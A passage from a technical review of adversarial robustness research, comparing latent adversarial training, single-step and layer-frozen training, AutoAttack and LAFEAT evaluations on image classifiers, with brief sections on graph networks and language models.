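In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues started from networks that PGD training had already made robust to attacks on the input. They measured how far a pixel attack moves the activations at a given layer by taking the largest change in any single neuron for each test image and averaging over the images. They then ran PGD on that layer's activations, allowing each neuron to change by up to a limit proportional to this average.

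On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks were less accurate under these hidden-layer attacks than under attacks on the pixels. Accuracy generally fell as the attacks moved to deeper layers, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers.

The radius comes from real attacks, but the ball can contain activations far more harmful than those the attacks produce. Suppose an attack on the pixels moves one neuron by 1 and 99 others by 0.1, and the tail gives each neuron a weight of 0.1. The tail's output then changes by at most 1.09. A ball of radius 1 allows all 100 neurons to change by 1, which can change the output by 10. A network that easily withstands the pixel attack may therefore fail on other activations in the ball.

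Kumari and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who can change only the input could exploit the fragile layers. Their latent attack finds a harmful activation, then adjusts the pixels within the permitted limits to bring the network's activation as close to it as possible, and repeats these two steps several times. The attack left 47.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 47.41% for ten-step PGD, and 22.87% on CIFAR-100, against 23.01% for PGD. It was clearly stronger than PGD only on MNIST, where it left 90.78% accuracy against 92.52%.

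If allowed images could produce most of the harmful activations, a latent attack aimed at those activations should have fooled the classifier on many more images than PGD did. It did not, so either no allowed image produces most of them, or the attack was poor at finding the images that do.

### Fine-tuning at a hidden layer

Kumari and colleagues then used latent adversarial training (LAT) to fine-tune the robust networks. For each batch they run PGD twice, once on the pixels and once on the activations of a chosen layer, and minimise

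$$\omega\,L_{\text{input attack}}+(1-\omega)\,L_{\text{hidden attack}}.$$

The best value of $\omega$ on CIFAR-10 was 0.2, which puts most of the weight on the hidden attack. For each batch, the method sets the hidden radius based on how far the input attack moves the hidden activations. If the activations grow tenfold, the radius does too, so the network cannot weaken the hidden attack by inflating them.

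Fine-tuning took one to five passes through the training data. For comparison, Kumari and colleagues also fine-tuned the same networks with PGD applied only to the pixels. The table gives accuracy under 100-step PGD with a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine.

| Data | Pixels only, attacked | LAT, attacked | Pixels only, unaltered | LAT, unaltered |
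|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 53.04% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 26.41% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 59.97% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 20.11% | 91.83% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 93.31% | 98.40% | 98.38% |

LAT improved accuracy under attack by four to seven points on every dataset except MNIST, where there was little room for improvement. The pixel-only comparison makes it unlikely that extra training alone caused the gains. Random perturbations don't explain them either, because adding Gaussian noise to the same hidden layer left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 46.41%.

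Training with a one-step hidden attack helped much less, giving only 48.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the multi-step search inside the ball seems to matter. The table reports the best layer for each data set, which could exaggerate the gain. But when Kumari and colleagues picked one of four layers at random for each training step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 53.50%, so the choice of layer can't account for much of the gain.

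LAT might also have made the loss harder for PGD to maximize without making the network more robust. To check this, Kumari and colleagues tried attacks that don't use the network's own gradients, including one that transfers adversarial images from another network. On CIFAR-10, the LAT network was still more accurate under these attacks than the comparison network. This is evidence against the gain coming entirely from misleading gradients, although such attacks are usually weaker than a good gradient attack.

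Each update adjusts all the weights, so the gain could have come from changes to the front, the tail or both. Repeating the fine-tuning with the front frozen would help show which, but Kumari and colleagues did not do this.

### Why one-step training can collapse

LAT makes adversarial training longer because it starts from a network that is already robust and then runs two attacks per batch. In *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, Park and Lee (2021) aimed to use hidden perturbations to make training faster. They started from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction given by its gradient. FGSM needs only one gradient calculation, but networks trained on it are prone to catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse under PGD described earlier, which can happen within a single pass through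 the data.

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear over the allowed set. Suppose instead that an image's loss is $4t(1-t)$ when the attack moves a fraction $t$ of the full distance. The loss rises at first, so FGSM jumps to $t=1$, where the loss is 0, and misses the maximum of 1 at $t=1/2$. Training on the point at $t=1$ doesn't penalize the high loss at the midpoint, which PGD can find because it takes smaller steps.

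Park and Lee observed this pattern in collapsed networks, which had fairly low loss at the full step but could still be fooled by smaller perturbations. They also compared the gradient at each clean image with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy. The two suddenly stopped agreeing when the network lost its robustness, as expected if the loss had become strongly curved.

### One step at several layers

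The backward pass that gives FGSM its pixel gradients also gives the gradients at every hidden layer. Park and Lee's single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT) uses both. At the pixels and at two hidden layers, it adds

$$\delta_k=\eta_k\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_k),$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the clean image's loss at layer $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the step size. The network then processes the image again with all three perturbations in place and trains on the resulting loss. This takes about as long as FGSM training.

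Park and Lee argue that the hidden perturbations keep the loss close to linear. To first order, the perturbation at layer $k$ raises the loss by

$$g_k^{\mathsf T}\delta_k=\eta_k\sum_i|g_{k,i}|=\eta_k\|g_k\|_1.$$

For example, if the gradient is (3, −1) and the step size is 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1) and the loss rises by about 0.4. Lowering the perturbed loss therefore also tends to shrink the gradients at the chosen layers.

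The next step of the argument is weaker. To get from small gradients to low curvature, Park and Lee approximate the matrix of second derivatives by $g_kg_k^{\mathsf T}$. The curvature this gives in any direction $u$ is $(g_k^{\mathsf T}u)^2$, which is never negative, so the approximation cannot represent a loss that curves downwards, as the bump that defeats FGSM does. At $t=0$, the bump has slope 4 and second derivative −8, but the approximation gives the square of the slope, 16. The case for SLAT therefore has to rest mainly on its experiments.

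Park and Lee trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They attacked it with PGD, using 50 steps and ten random starts, and with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Their comparison included two versions of FGSM training, one that starts from a random point and one, gradient alignment, that penalises disagreement between gradients at nearby points.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
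|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 84.86% | 51.63% | 48.65% | 383.2 |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 82.88% | 48.90% | 46.22% | 297.9 |
| SLAT | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% | 104.6 |
| FGSM | 87.42% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 100.5 |
| FGSM with a random start | 90.76% | 3.90% | 0.44% | 99.7 |

Training with the two hidden perturbations prevented the collapse and took four minutes longer than training with FGSM alone. SLAT reached most of the robustness of PGD training in a little over a quarter of the time. It also avoided collapse on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where its AutoAttack accuracy was two to three points lower than with PGD training.

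SLAT perturbs the pixels and two early hidden layers, and this choice of layers mattered a great deal. When Park and Lee perturbed the pixels and two later hidden layers instead, accuracy under PGD fell to 0.00%. Perturbing all four hidden layers prevented this collapse, but AutoAttack accuracy was 43.58%, slightly lower than with the two early layers, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 81.41%. Training on hidden perturbations therefore does not automatically protect against attacks on the input, even when the pixels are also perturbed during training.

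Park and Lee used a step of 8/255 at every layer, although hidden activations don't share the scale of pixel values. A network could reduce the effect of this fixed step by making its activations larger, which would also shrink the hidden gradients. The small hidden gradients that Park and Lee measured after training are therefore ambiguous evidence for their explanation. They also found smaller gradients at the pixels, which is more convincing because the network can't rescale its input.

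### Checking the scores with AutoAttack

AutoAttack reduces the risk that a defence looks robust because its designers chose a weak or badly tuned attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a combination of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and Square Attack searches at random without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

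Combining equally strong attacks can still lower the measured accuracy, because they may succeed on different images. If one attack succeeds on the first 50 of 100 images and another on the last 50, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 0% under the two combined.

In Park and Lee's experiment, SLAT's accuracy was 2.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the PGD-trained network's accuracy was 3.0 points lower. SLAT's robustness was therefore no more specific to PGD than the robustness from ordinary adversarial training. Park and Lee tested their own networks, but AutoAttack's fixed settings gave them little room to weaken the attack by accident.

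Kumari and colleagues published their LAT scores the year before AutoAttack appeared. Other networks with similar claimed accuracy lost three to four percentage points under AutoAttack. A similar drop on CIFAR-10 would leave the LAT network at roughly 49% or 50%, still above the comparison network's 46.19% under PGD. Measuring LAT's advantage fairly would require AutoAttack scores for both networks.

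All of these figures are far below the best results on CIFAR-10. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Several networks near the top trained on 50 million or more additional synthetic images. Comparing a network with a similar one trained on similar data is therefore more informative about hidden perturbations than looking at absolute scores.

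### Attacks guided by hidden features

Some defences lose much more than three or four points when the attack improves. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, built an attack that uses hidden features to choose changes to the pixels. It works in three steps:

1. Freeze the network under attack and train a small classifier on the output of each of its main blocks. Each classifier averages the block's features over the image and applies one layer of weighted sums.
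2. Choose the block whose classifier is most useful to the attack. This is usually the last block but one.
3. Run a form of PGD on the pixels that raises a mixture of the losses of the hidden classifier and the full network. If the hidden classifier is already wrong, raise only the full network's loss.

Every perturbation stays within the permitted pixel limits, and an attack succeeds only if the full network gives a wrong answer. Spurious points therefore can't affect the score.

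Yu and colleagues tested 20 published CIFAR-10 defences, including YOPO, a method for speeding up adversarial training. The table below shows YOPO and some of the largest failures. Manifold regularisation is meant to keep the loss smooth around each image, and feature scattering trains on images whose features lie far from those of the originals. Another defence restricts where hidden activations may lie.

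| Defence | Claimed | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.22% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 69.01% | 36.64% | 36.02% |
| Restricted hidden activations | 32.32% | 19.42% | 0.28% | 0.06% |
| YOPO | 47.98% | 46.15% | 44.83% | 44.73% |

The network trained with manifold regularisation classified more than three quarters of the images correctly under PGD, but almost none under LAFEAT. A good PGD score alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness, particularly for a defence that changes the shape of the loss.

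AutoAttack found nearly all of these failures without using hidden features. In the version shown, LAFEAT lowered the scores by at most about one more point, although it needed less computation in the worst case. Hidden features still seem to have helped LAFEAT. When Yu and colleagues added its four main techniques one at a time in different orders, the hidden classifiers consistently lowered accuracy the most on average.

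Yu and colleagues also tried to use the hidden classifiers for defence. They trained two networks with seven-step PGD, and in one of them also trained hidden classifiers on the attacked images. That network classified 83.53% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 79.56% for the other. Under the LAFEAT attack, the figures were 41.26% and 41.05%. This difference of 21 images out of 10,000 is too small to establish a defensive benefit from a single pair of networks.

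### Other ways to make the search cheaper

*You Only Propagate Once* (2019), which introduced YOPO, reduces the cost of an attack on the pixels by confining most of its steps to the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixel perturbation $\delta$ is

$$\nabla_\delta L=J_1(x+\delta)^{\mathsf T}p,$$

where $J_1$ contains the derivatives of the first layer's output with respect to the pixels, and $p$ is the gradient of the loss at that output. Ordinary PGD recalculates both at every step. YOPO keeps $p$ fixed for several steps and recalculates only the part that belongs to the first layer, so most steps avoid the rest of the network. The drawback is that $p$ becomes less accurate as the perturbation changes.

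Published scores for YOPO differ widely. The network that Yu and colleagues tested had 44.83% accuracy under AutoAttack. Park and Lee trained their own version, which reached only 32.79% and varied widely between runs. Training took 62.5 minutes, compared with 104.6 for SLAT. They used the same network and optimisation settings for every method, which may not have suited YOPO. Since the published YOPO network was about as robust as SLAT, their experiment does not establish that perturbing hidden activations is the better way to save time.

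Another method reuses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. In Park and Lee's comparison, it took 119.4 minutes to train and reached 41.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. SLAT was faster and more accurate in that setting.

In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) replace the search with a penalty on a few directions that they calculate directly. At each ReLU layer, they subtract the values before the ReLU from the values after it. If the values before it are (3, −1, −2), the ReLU gives (3, 0, 0) and the difference is (0, 1, 2). They pass this difference through all the later weighted sums, leaving out the ReLUs, to get a change in the class scores. They then add a random multiple of that change to the network's scores and penalise the network if its prediction changes or becomes less certain.

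The result is similar to perturbing each hidden layer along one known direction, with a tail that contains no ReLUs. For Johnson and Rim's MNIST network, the calculation also gives seven matching directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space. Much of the network's vulnerability to attack lies along these directions. When Johnson and Rim removed them from perturbations AutoAttack had found, the share of images that fooled the network fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

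A pass through the training data took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 seconds for 40-step PGD training. When the perturbation's Euclidean length was at most 1% of the image's, accuracy under AutoAttack was 99.27% for Johnson and Rim's method, 99.20% for PGD training and 99.17% for an ordinary network. Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method was as robust as PGD training to small perturbations, but at this size the ordinary network did almost as well without adversarial training.

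The methods differ more at larger perturbations. When the perturbation's length was 15% of the image's, the ordinary network kept 17.54% accuracy, Johnson and Rim's network 60.33% and the PGD-trained network 76.03%. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, the accuracies were 25.00%, 70.05% and 88.67%. The calculated directions gave considerable protection with a small fraction of the computation, but less than a full search did. Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST, and neither their network nor the PGD-trained one kept useful accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the usual limit for that data set.

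## Experiments that compare layers: which must be trained and which can be frozen

Methods that update every layer can't show what a network loses when some layers are frozen. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because frozen early layers can cause mistakes that the later layers can't correct, however they are trained.

### The error floor of a frozen front

*A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) shows how to calculate a lower limit on these mistakes for all classifiers that share the same early layers. An earlier paper, *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021), derived such a limit for all possible classifiers.

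Suppose an attacker can change two images from different classes, $u$ and $v$, within the permitted limits so that the front $g$ produces the same activations for both. The tail must then give the same answer for both, which is wrong for at least one of them. If the tail outputs probabilities, and $q_u$ and $q_v$ are the lowest probabilities the attacker can make it assign to the correct classes of $u$ and $v$, then $q_u+q_v\le 1$.

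The smallest perturbation size that allows a collision is

$$\varepsilon_g(u,v)=\min\{\varepsilon : g(u+\delta)=g(v+\delta') \text{ for some } \|\delta\|,\|\delta'\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Bhagoji and colleagues illustrate this with a front that applies a ReLU to each coordinate of a two-dimensional input. Let $u=(1,4)$ and $v=(9,-5)$. The attacker moves $u$ to $(4,0)$ and $v$ to $(4,-5)$, each a Euclidean distance of 5. The ReLU turns −5 into 0, so the front outputs $(4,0)$ in both cases.

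If the front could still learn, the attacker might have to move the two inputs themselves to the same point, and the halfway point is $\sqrt{145}/2\approx 6.02$ from each. For perturbation sizes from 5 up to just under 6.02, some network can therefore protect both examples, but none with this frozen front can. A front that passed on only the first coordinate would be worse, because perturbations of size 4 could make its outputs for the two inputs identical.

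If the two examples are equally common, a collision means the error under attack is at least 50% and the average cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. With more examples, these minimums depend on which ones collide. If one image collides with three images of the other class, a tail can misclassify only that image, for an error of 25%. If the four images instead form two separate colliding pairs, the error is at least 50%.

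Finding collisions in a ReLU network is a non-convex problem. Bhagoji and colleagues solve a convex problem for one on/off pattern at a time, then move to a neighbouring pattern if that could bring the collision closer. Their search can stop too early and miss collisions, which makes the calculated lower bound looser but still valid. A search based on PGD found far fewer collisions.

The experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and small networks with hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons. Freezing just the first layer's weighted sums raised the floor above the limit for all classifiers. Including the first ReLU raised it considerably further, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Narrower networks had higher floors, and adversarial training of the frozen layers lowered the floor.

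### When the front loses no information

The lower bound can miss serious faults in early layers that map every input to a different activation. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* points out that Bhagoji and colleagues' framework counts any such layers as perfectly robust, because later layers could in principle undo their effects. The framework therefore attributes all vulnerability to layers that reduce the number of dimensions. In convolutional networks, the intermediate layers usually have more outputs than the image has pixel values, so the calculation reveals little about them.

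*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* adds a random linear projection after the front of the network to reduce the activations to fewer dimensions, then looks for collisions among the projected activations.

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the classes differ only in the second of two inputs, with $u=(0,1)$ and $v=(0,-1)$. One front passes both inputs on unchanged, while another multiplies the second input by 0.001. Neither loses information, so both have a collision size of 1. If the projection is, for example, the sum of the two outputs, a collision requires perturbations of size $1/\sqrt2\approx 0.71$ with the first front but only about 0.001 with the second, because a tiny change to the first input cancels the shrunken difference between the classes.

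The compressed score is useful for comparing fronts, but it isn't a lower bound on the real network's error, because the real tail receives all the activations and could multiply the second one by 1,000. Only an experiment can show whether training would produce such a tail.

### Freezing ordinary and adversarially trained fronts

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 in two rounds. In the first round, they trained a whole network, either on unaltered images or on PGD attacks. In the second, they froze the layers up to some cut, reset the later layers to random weights and trained them again, with or without attacks. They repeated this for every possible cut in a residual network (ResNet) and a VGG network.

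All attacks perturbed the pixels by up to 8/255. The table gives the ResNet's accuracy under 100-step PGD. The network has one initial convolution, four groups of convolutions and an output layer.

| Frozen layers | Adversarial front, adversarial tail | Ordinary front, adversarial tail | Adversarial front, ordinary tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.38% | 48.38% | 0.00% |
| First convolution | 48.36% | 47.59% | 0.00% |
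| First convolution and one group | 47.53% | 43.10% | 1.43% |
| First convolution and two groups | 47.25% | 17.45% | 12.47% |
| First convolution and three groups | 45.13% | Random guessing | 29.34% |
| All but the output layer | 48.06% | Random guessing | 45.05% |

Freezing the earlier layers did little harm if they had been adversarially trained, no matter how many were frozen. If they had been trained normally, the later layers could compensate for a few frozen layers, but training failed completely once the frozen part reached the third group of layers.

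Freezing layers after ordinary training did much less damage at the end of the network than at the start. When Bakiskan and colleagues froze the last group of layers and the output layer, then retrained all the earlier layers on adversarial examples, accuracy under attack reached 45.81%. When they froze the first three groups instead, the remaining layers could not learn at all.

One reason may be that the perturbation grows as it passes through early layers that have had only ordinary training. Bakiskan and colleagues measured the change in each layer's output relative to the output's size. This ratio rose rapidly in the early layers of the ordinarily trained network, whereas adversarial training limited the increase. A late layer therefore receives a much larger disturbance after ordinarily trained layers than after adversarially trained ones.

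The tail may have failed because of the optimisation settings, which were the same for every cut, so the collapse does not prove that the ordinary front had a high error floor. The tail might have learned if the attacks had started weaker and gradually become stronger.

The claim in the paper's title relies partly on the loss under attack, which is a questionable measure here. Freezing the first convolution and one group of an adversarially trained network, then training the later layers normally, roughly halved this loss, from 38.1 to 19.8, but only 1.43% of images were still classified correctly under attack. For a badly misclassified image, cross-entropy is roughly the gap between the highest score and the correct class's score. Halving every score would therefore halve the loss without correcting any answers.

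Changing one layer at a time gives better evidence. Bakiskan and colleagues took the adversarially trained ResNet, reset a single layer and retrained only that layer on unaltered images. Accuracy under attack fell to 14.09% when they did this to the first convolution, but only to 39.17% for the last one. In the VGG network, doing the same to the second convolution reduced it to 2.14%. They ran each experiment once, so small differences between layers may be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

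COLT's first stage trains the whole network on pixel attacks before freezing anything, so the results for adversarially trained early layers are more relevant. They suggest that freezing need not reduce robustness much. However, Bakiskan and colleagues' early layers had completed a full round of joint training, and the new later layers were trained on pixel attacks rather than on points from a zonotope.

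### Reusing robust features

Freezing robust early layers also helps developers adapt a network to a new task without repeating adversarial training. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi and colleagues (2019) took wide residual networks trained to resist PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reset the last few blocks, and retrained them on unaltered images. Robustness did not drop when they retrained only the final layers, so they concluded that robustness came mainly from the features the earlier layers produced.

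Bakiskan and colleagues found a small loss of accuracy under attack in the same situation. Retraining only the output layer on unaltered images lowered it from 48.38% to 45.05% for their ResNet and from 42.46% to 38.51% for their VGG network.

*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, reports that Shafahi and colleagues' networks kept or improved their robustness on a new task when only the output layer and batch normalisation changed. Retraining more blocks without attacks sharply reduced both accuracy and robustness. Robust early layers limit how far an attack can move the activations, but several newly trained layers can amplify a small shift into a wrong answer.

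### Training only the critical layers

Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, freeze layers to reduce overfitting. During long adversarial training, robustness on new images can fall while robustness on the training images continues to improve. Their method, criticality-leveraged adversarial training (CLAT), tries to prevent this by updating only the layers that amplify attacks the most.

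Let $F_i(x)$ be the output of layer $i$ for image $x$, and $N_i$ the number of values in it. CLAT defines the layer's weakness $W_i$ and criticality $C_i$ as

$$W_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\|_2\Big],\qquad C_i=\frac{W_i}{W_{i-1}}.$$

If three successive layers have weaknesses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the second has criticality 1.5 and the third has criticality 3, so CLAT would choose the third. The first layer of a network has no predecessor, so its criticality is its weakness.

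CLAT runs one PGD attack on the network's output and measures how far it moves the activations at each layer, because finding the worst perturbation separately for every layer would require a lot of computation. The index therefore measures the effect of that one attack, which may not be the worst for a given hidden layer.

In the main experiments, CLAT starts after 50 passes of adversarial training and runs for another 50. It minimises the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty on how far a pixel attack can move the chosen layers' outputs. Every ten passes it recalculates the index and may choose different layers. The attack always acts on the pixels, so it creates no spurious points.

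The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel. The networks differ in architecture and size.

| Network | Share of weights CLAT trains at a time | PGD training | PGD training, then CLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 3.1% | 47.56% | 49.91% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 3.0% | 54.32% | 57.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 3.4% | 46.22% | 49.45% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 2.7% | 51.50% | 52.88% |
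| VGG-19 | 0.6% | 40.42% | 41.72% |
| ResNet-18 | 5.2% | 40.48% | 42.86% |

CLAT improved robustness by 1.3 to 3.3 points. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose by 1.0 to 2.4 points for the five networks with comparable scores on them. Gopal and colleagues ran each experiment at least ten times and report the lowest accuracy under attack.

For ResNet-50, the choice of layers was essential. Choosing random layers instead of critical ones reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 40.29%, below the 46.22% from PGD training alone. Keeping the initial choice of critical layers throughout, so that the same layers stayed frozen, gave 46.08%, no benefit over PGD training alone. These results favour freezing layers temporarily, whereas COLT freezes them permanently.

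CLAT's highest-ranked layer on CIFAR-10 was the 11th in ResNet-18 and the 34th in ResNet-50, so it does not single out the early layers. This needn't contradict Bakiskan and colleagues, who measured the damage from replacing a robust layer with an ordinary one. CLAT calculates its index after the whole network has been adversarially trained, when the early layers may no longer be the weakest.

The index also depends on the scale of the activations. Rescaling can weaken a fixed-radius attack without changing a network's answers, and the same rescaling raises one layer's criticality and lowers the next layer's by the same factor. CLAT's rankings were stable across samples of images, so the measurement is repeatable, but this doesn't show that it is independent of scale.

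Ranking networks by movement in their hidden layers can also give a different order than ranking them by accuracy under attack. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 45 small MNIST networks against three kinds of one-step attack. When they tested each network on the kind of attack it had trained on, the group that lost the least accuracy had the largest movement in its last hidden layer at the larger perturbation sizes.

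Part of that disagreement came from comparing attacks of unequal strength. An ordinary network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under one attack but only 5.5 under another of the same nominal size. When Ismalej and colleagues applied the strongest FGSM attack to all the groups, the FGSM-trained networks lost the least accuracy and had the smallest hidden movement. Hidden movement can help researchers choose which layers to train, but they still need to measure accuracy under a common attack to tell whether the choice worked.

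### Training one module at a time

*FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest direct test of stagewise freezing. It is designed for phones and other small devices that train a shared network on their own data and send only updated weights to a server. Many of these devices don't have enough memory to adversarially train the whole network.

FedProphet divides the network into modules and trains them in order. Each module gets a temporary linear classifier, so it can learn to recognise classes before the later modules exist. After training a module, FedProphet freezes it and uses its outputs as inputs to the next. The attack on the first module perturbs pixels, while the attacks on later modules perturb activations within a ball. Dividing a VGG network into seven modules reduced the memory needed on CIFAR-10 by 80%, from 302 to about 60 megabytes.

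Tang and colleagues prove a conditional guarantee for the whole network. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest permitted change to the image. Suppose that changing the input to module $m$ by at most $\varepsilon_{m-1}$ changes its output by at most $\varepsilon_m$, and that every permitted change to the last module's input raises its loss by less than $c$. Then every permitted change to the image raises the whole network's loss by less than $c$. The proof applies the containment argument to each module's ball in turn.

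To keep each $\varepsilon_m$ finite, they add $\frac{\mu}{2}\|z\|_2^2$ to the module's loss, where $z$ is its output. Without this term, the activations could change enormously in directions that the temporary classifier ignores, and a later module might be sensitive to those directions. If the loss can rise by at most $c$, the term guarantees that the output moves by no more than

$$\frac{\|\nabla_z L\|_2}{\mu}+\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\mu}+\frac{\|\nabla_z L\|_2^2}{\mu^2}}.$$

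The bound can be very loose. Tang and colleagues found slight improvements for $\mu$ up to $10^{-5}$, but values of $10^{-4}$ or more could disrupt training. With $\mu=10^{-5}$, $c=0.1$ and a gradient of zero, the formula allows a movement of about 141. The classification loss can add curvature around particular images, which would tighten the bound, but the added term alone does not ensure a small radius.

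FedProphet sets the radius for hidden perturbations by measuring how far attacks move each frozen module's output, averaging the largest movements it finds, and multiplying the average by an adjustable factor that can start as low as 0.3. The factor increases if accuracy on unaltered images is too high relative to accuracy under attack, compared with the previous module, and decreases if it is too low. Tang and colleagues chose this method over the radii that the guarantee requires because large hidden perturbations reduced accuracy and sometimes prevented training from converging. The resulting ball may leave out activations that an attack can reach, so the trained network has no proof of robustness.

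The standard version also lets devices with spare memory train several consecutive modules together instead of just one. Tang and colleagues tested the method without this option. The table gives their results under 20-step PGD at 8/255 for a balanced mix of devices. Caltech-256 is a harder set of larger photographs in 256 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | Caltech-256, unaltered | Caltech-256, attacked |
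|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network jointly | 79.74% | 56.76% | 46.56% | 19.76% |
| FedProphet, some devices train several modules | 77.79% | 59.22% | 45.04% | 19.74% |
| FedProphet, strictly one module at a time | 71.66% | 57.18% | 14.67% | 7.93% |
| One module at a time, without adjusting the radius | 71.68% | 57.34% | 25.17% | 4.38% |

In FedProphet's CIFAR-10 experiments, strict module-by-module training was about as robust as joint training but eight points less accurate on unaltered images. On Caltech-256, it lost most of its accuracy and robustness. Letting some devices train several modules together almost closed the gap with joint training, so FedProphet's main results aren't evidence that strict freezing works well.

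Freezing may not be the only cause of the strict version's losses. Each early module learns from its own temporary classifier and receives no gradients from the later modules, so it may discard information that they need. COLT's joint first stage avoids this problem at the start. A fairer test of freezing would start two runs from the same jointly trained network and freeze layers one by one in only one run.

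### Reuse, rescue and equal computation

There is strong evidence, at least on CIFAR-10, that adversarially trained early layers can be reused. Bakiskan and colleagues froze these layers and retrained the later ones on attacks. Across all the split points they tested, this lost at most 3.6 points in the ResNet and 3.0 in the VGG network. But the early layers must first be adversarially trained, so reusing them does not reduce the computation needed for that original training.

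There is much weaker evidence that adversarially training the later layers can compensate for ordinarily trained early layers. In the VGG network, freezing one ordinarily trained convolution and its batch normalisation left 41.89% accuracy under attack, close to the original 42.46%. Accuracy fell to 33.45% with two frozen convolutions, and with four the later layers failed to learn. A few ordinarily trained layers may be tolerable, but these experiments give no reason to expect robust later layers to compensate for many of them.

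No experiment has tested whether stagewise training can match joint training with the same amount of computation. Bakiskan and colleagues trained their partly frozen networks for two full rounds and the joint network for one. CLAT used the usual total of 100 passes through the data, but it changed the loss and made frozen layers trainable again. FedProphet trained up to 10.8 times faster than joint training, but much of that gain came from avoiding transfers between a device's memory and its storage, which a machine with enough memory would not need. COLT's improvement from stage to stage does not answer the question either, because each new stage also added training.

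## Experiments with discrete inputs: language models and graph networks

PGD works on images because pixel values can change by small amounts. A language model's input is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't change by a small amount. In a graph, an edge between two nodes either exists or doesn't. An attacker can use the gradient to estimate which change would raise the loss, but has to try replacing whole tokens or adding and removing edges. Activations in these models can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels.

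Searching for attacks among activations can take far less computation than searching for them in text. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, counted the forward and backward passes that different defences need. Compared with ordinary training to refuse harmful requests, training on perturbed activations took nine times as much computation, while training on text attacks, which a program finds by trying substitutions, took 6,558 times as much.

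The drawback is that a perturbed activation usually doesn't correspond to any text. Miyato and colleagues noted this about their perturbed word embeddings and proposed the method only as a regulariser. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether such training also protects a model against text that an attacker can write.

### Graph networks

Jin and Zhang (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*, studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. A two-layer network of this kind computes

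$$Z=\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde A X W_1),\qquad \text{scores}=\tilde A Z W_2,$$

where $X$ holds the features of each node and multiplying by $\tilde A$ mixes each node's values with those of its neighbours. Finding the most harmful set of edges to add or delete is generally NP-hard. Jin and Zhang instead perturb $Z$, the first layer's output, and penalise the largest change this causes in the scores:

$$\max_{\|\zeta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|\tilde A(Z+\zeta)W_2-\tilde A Z W_2\big\|^2=\max_{\|\zeta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|\tilde A\zeta W_2\big\|^2.$$

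Here $\zeta_i$ is the perturbation at node $i$. Since $Z$ cancels, the penalty depends only on the graph and the second layer's weights. The network can therefore lower the penalty by making its activations larger.

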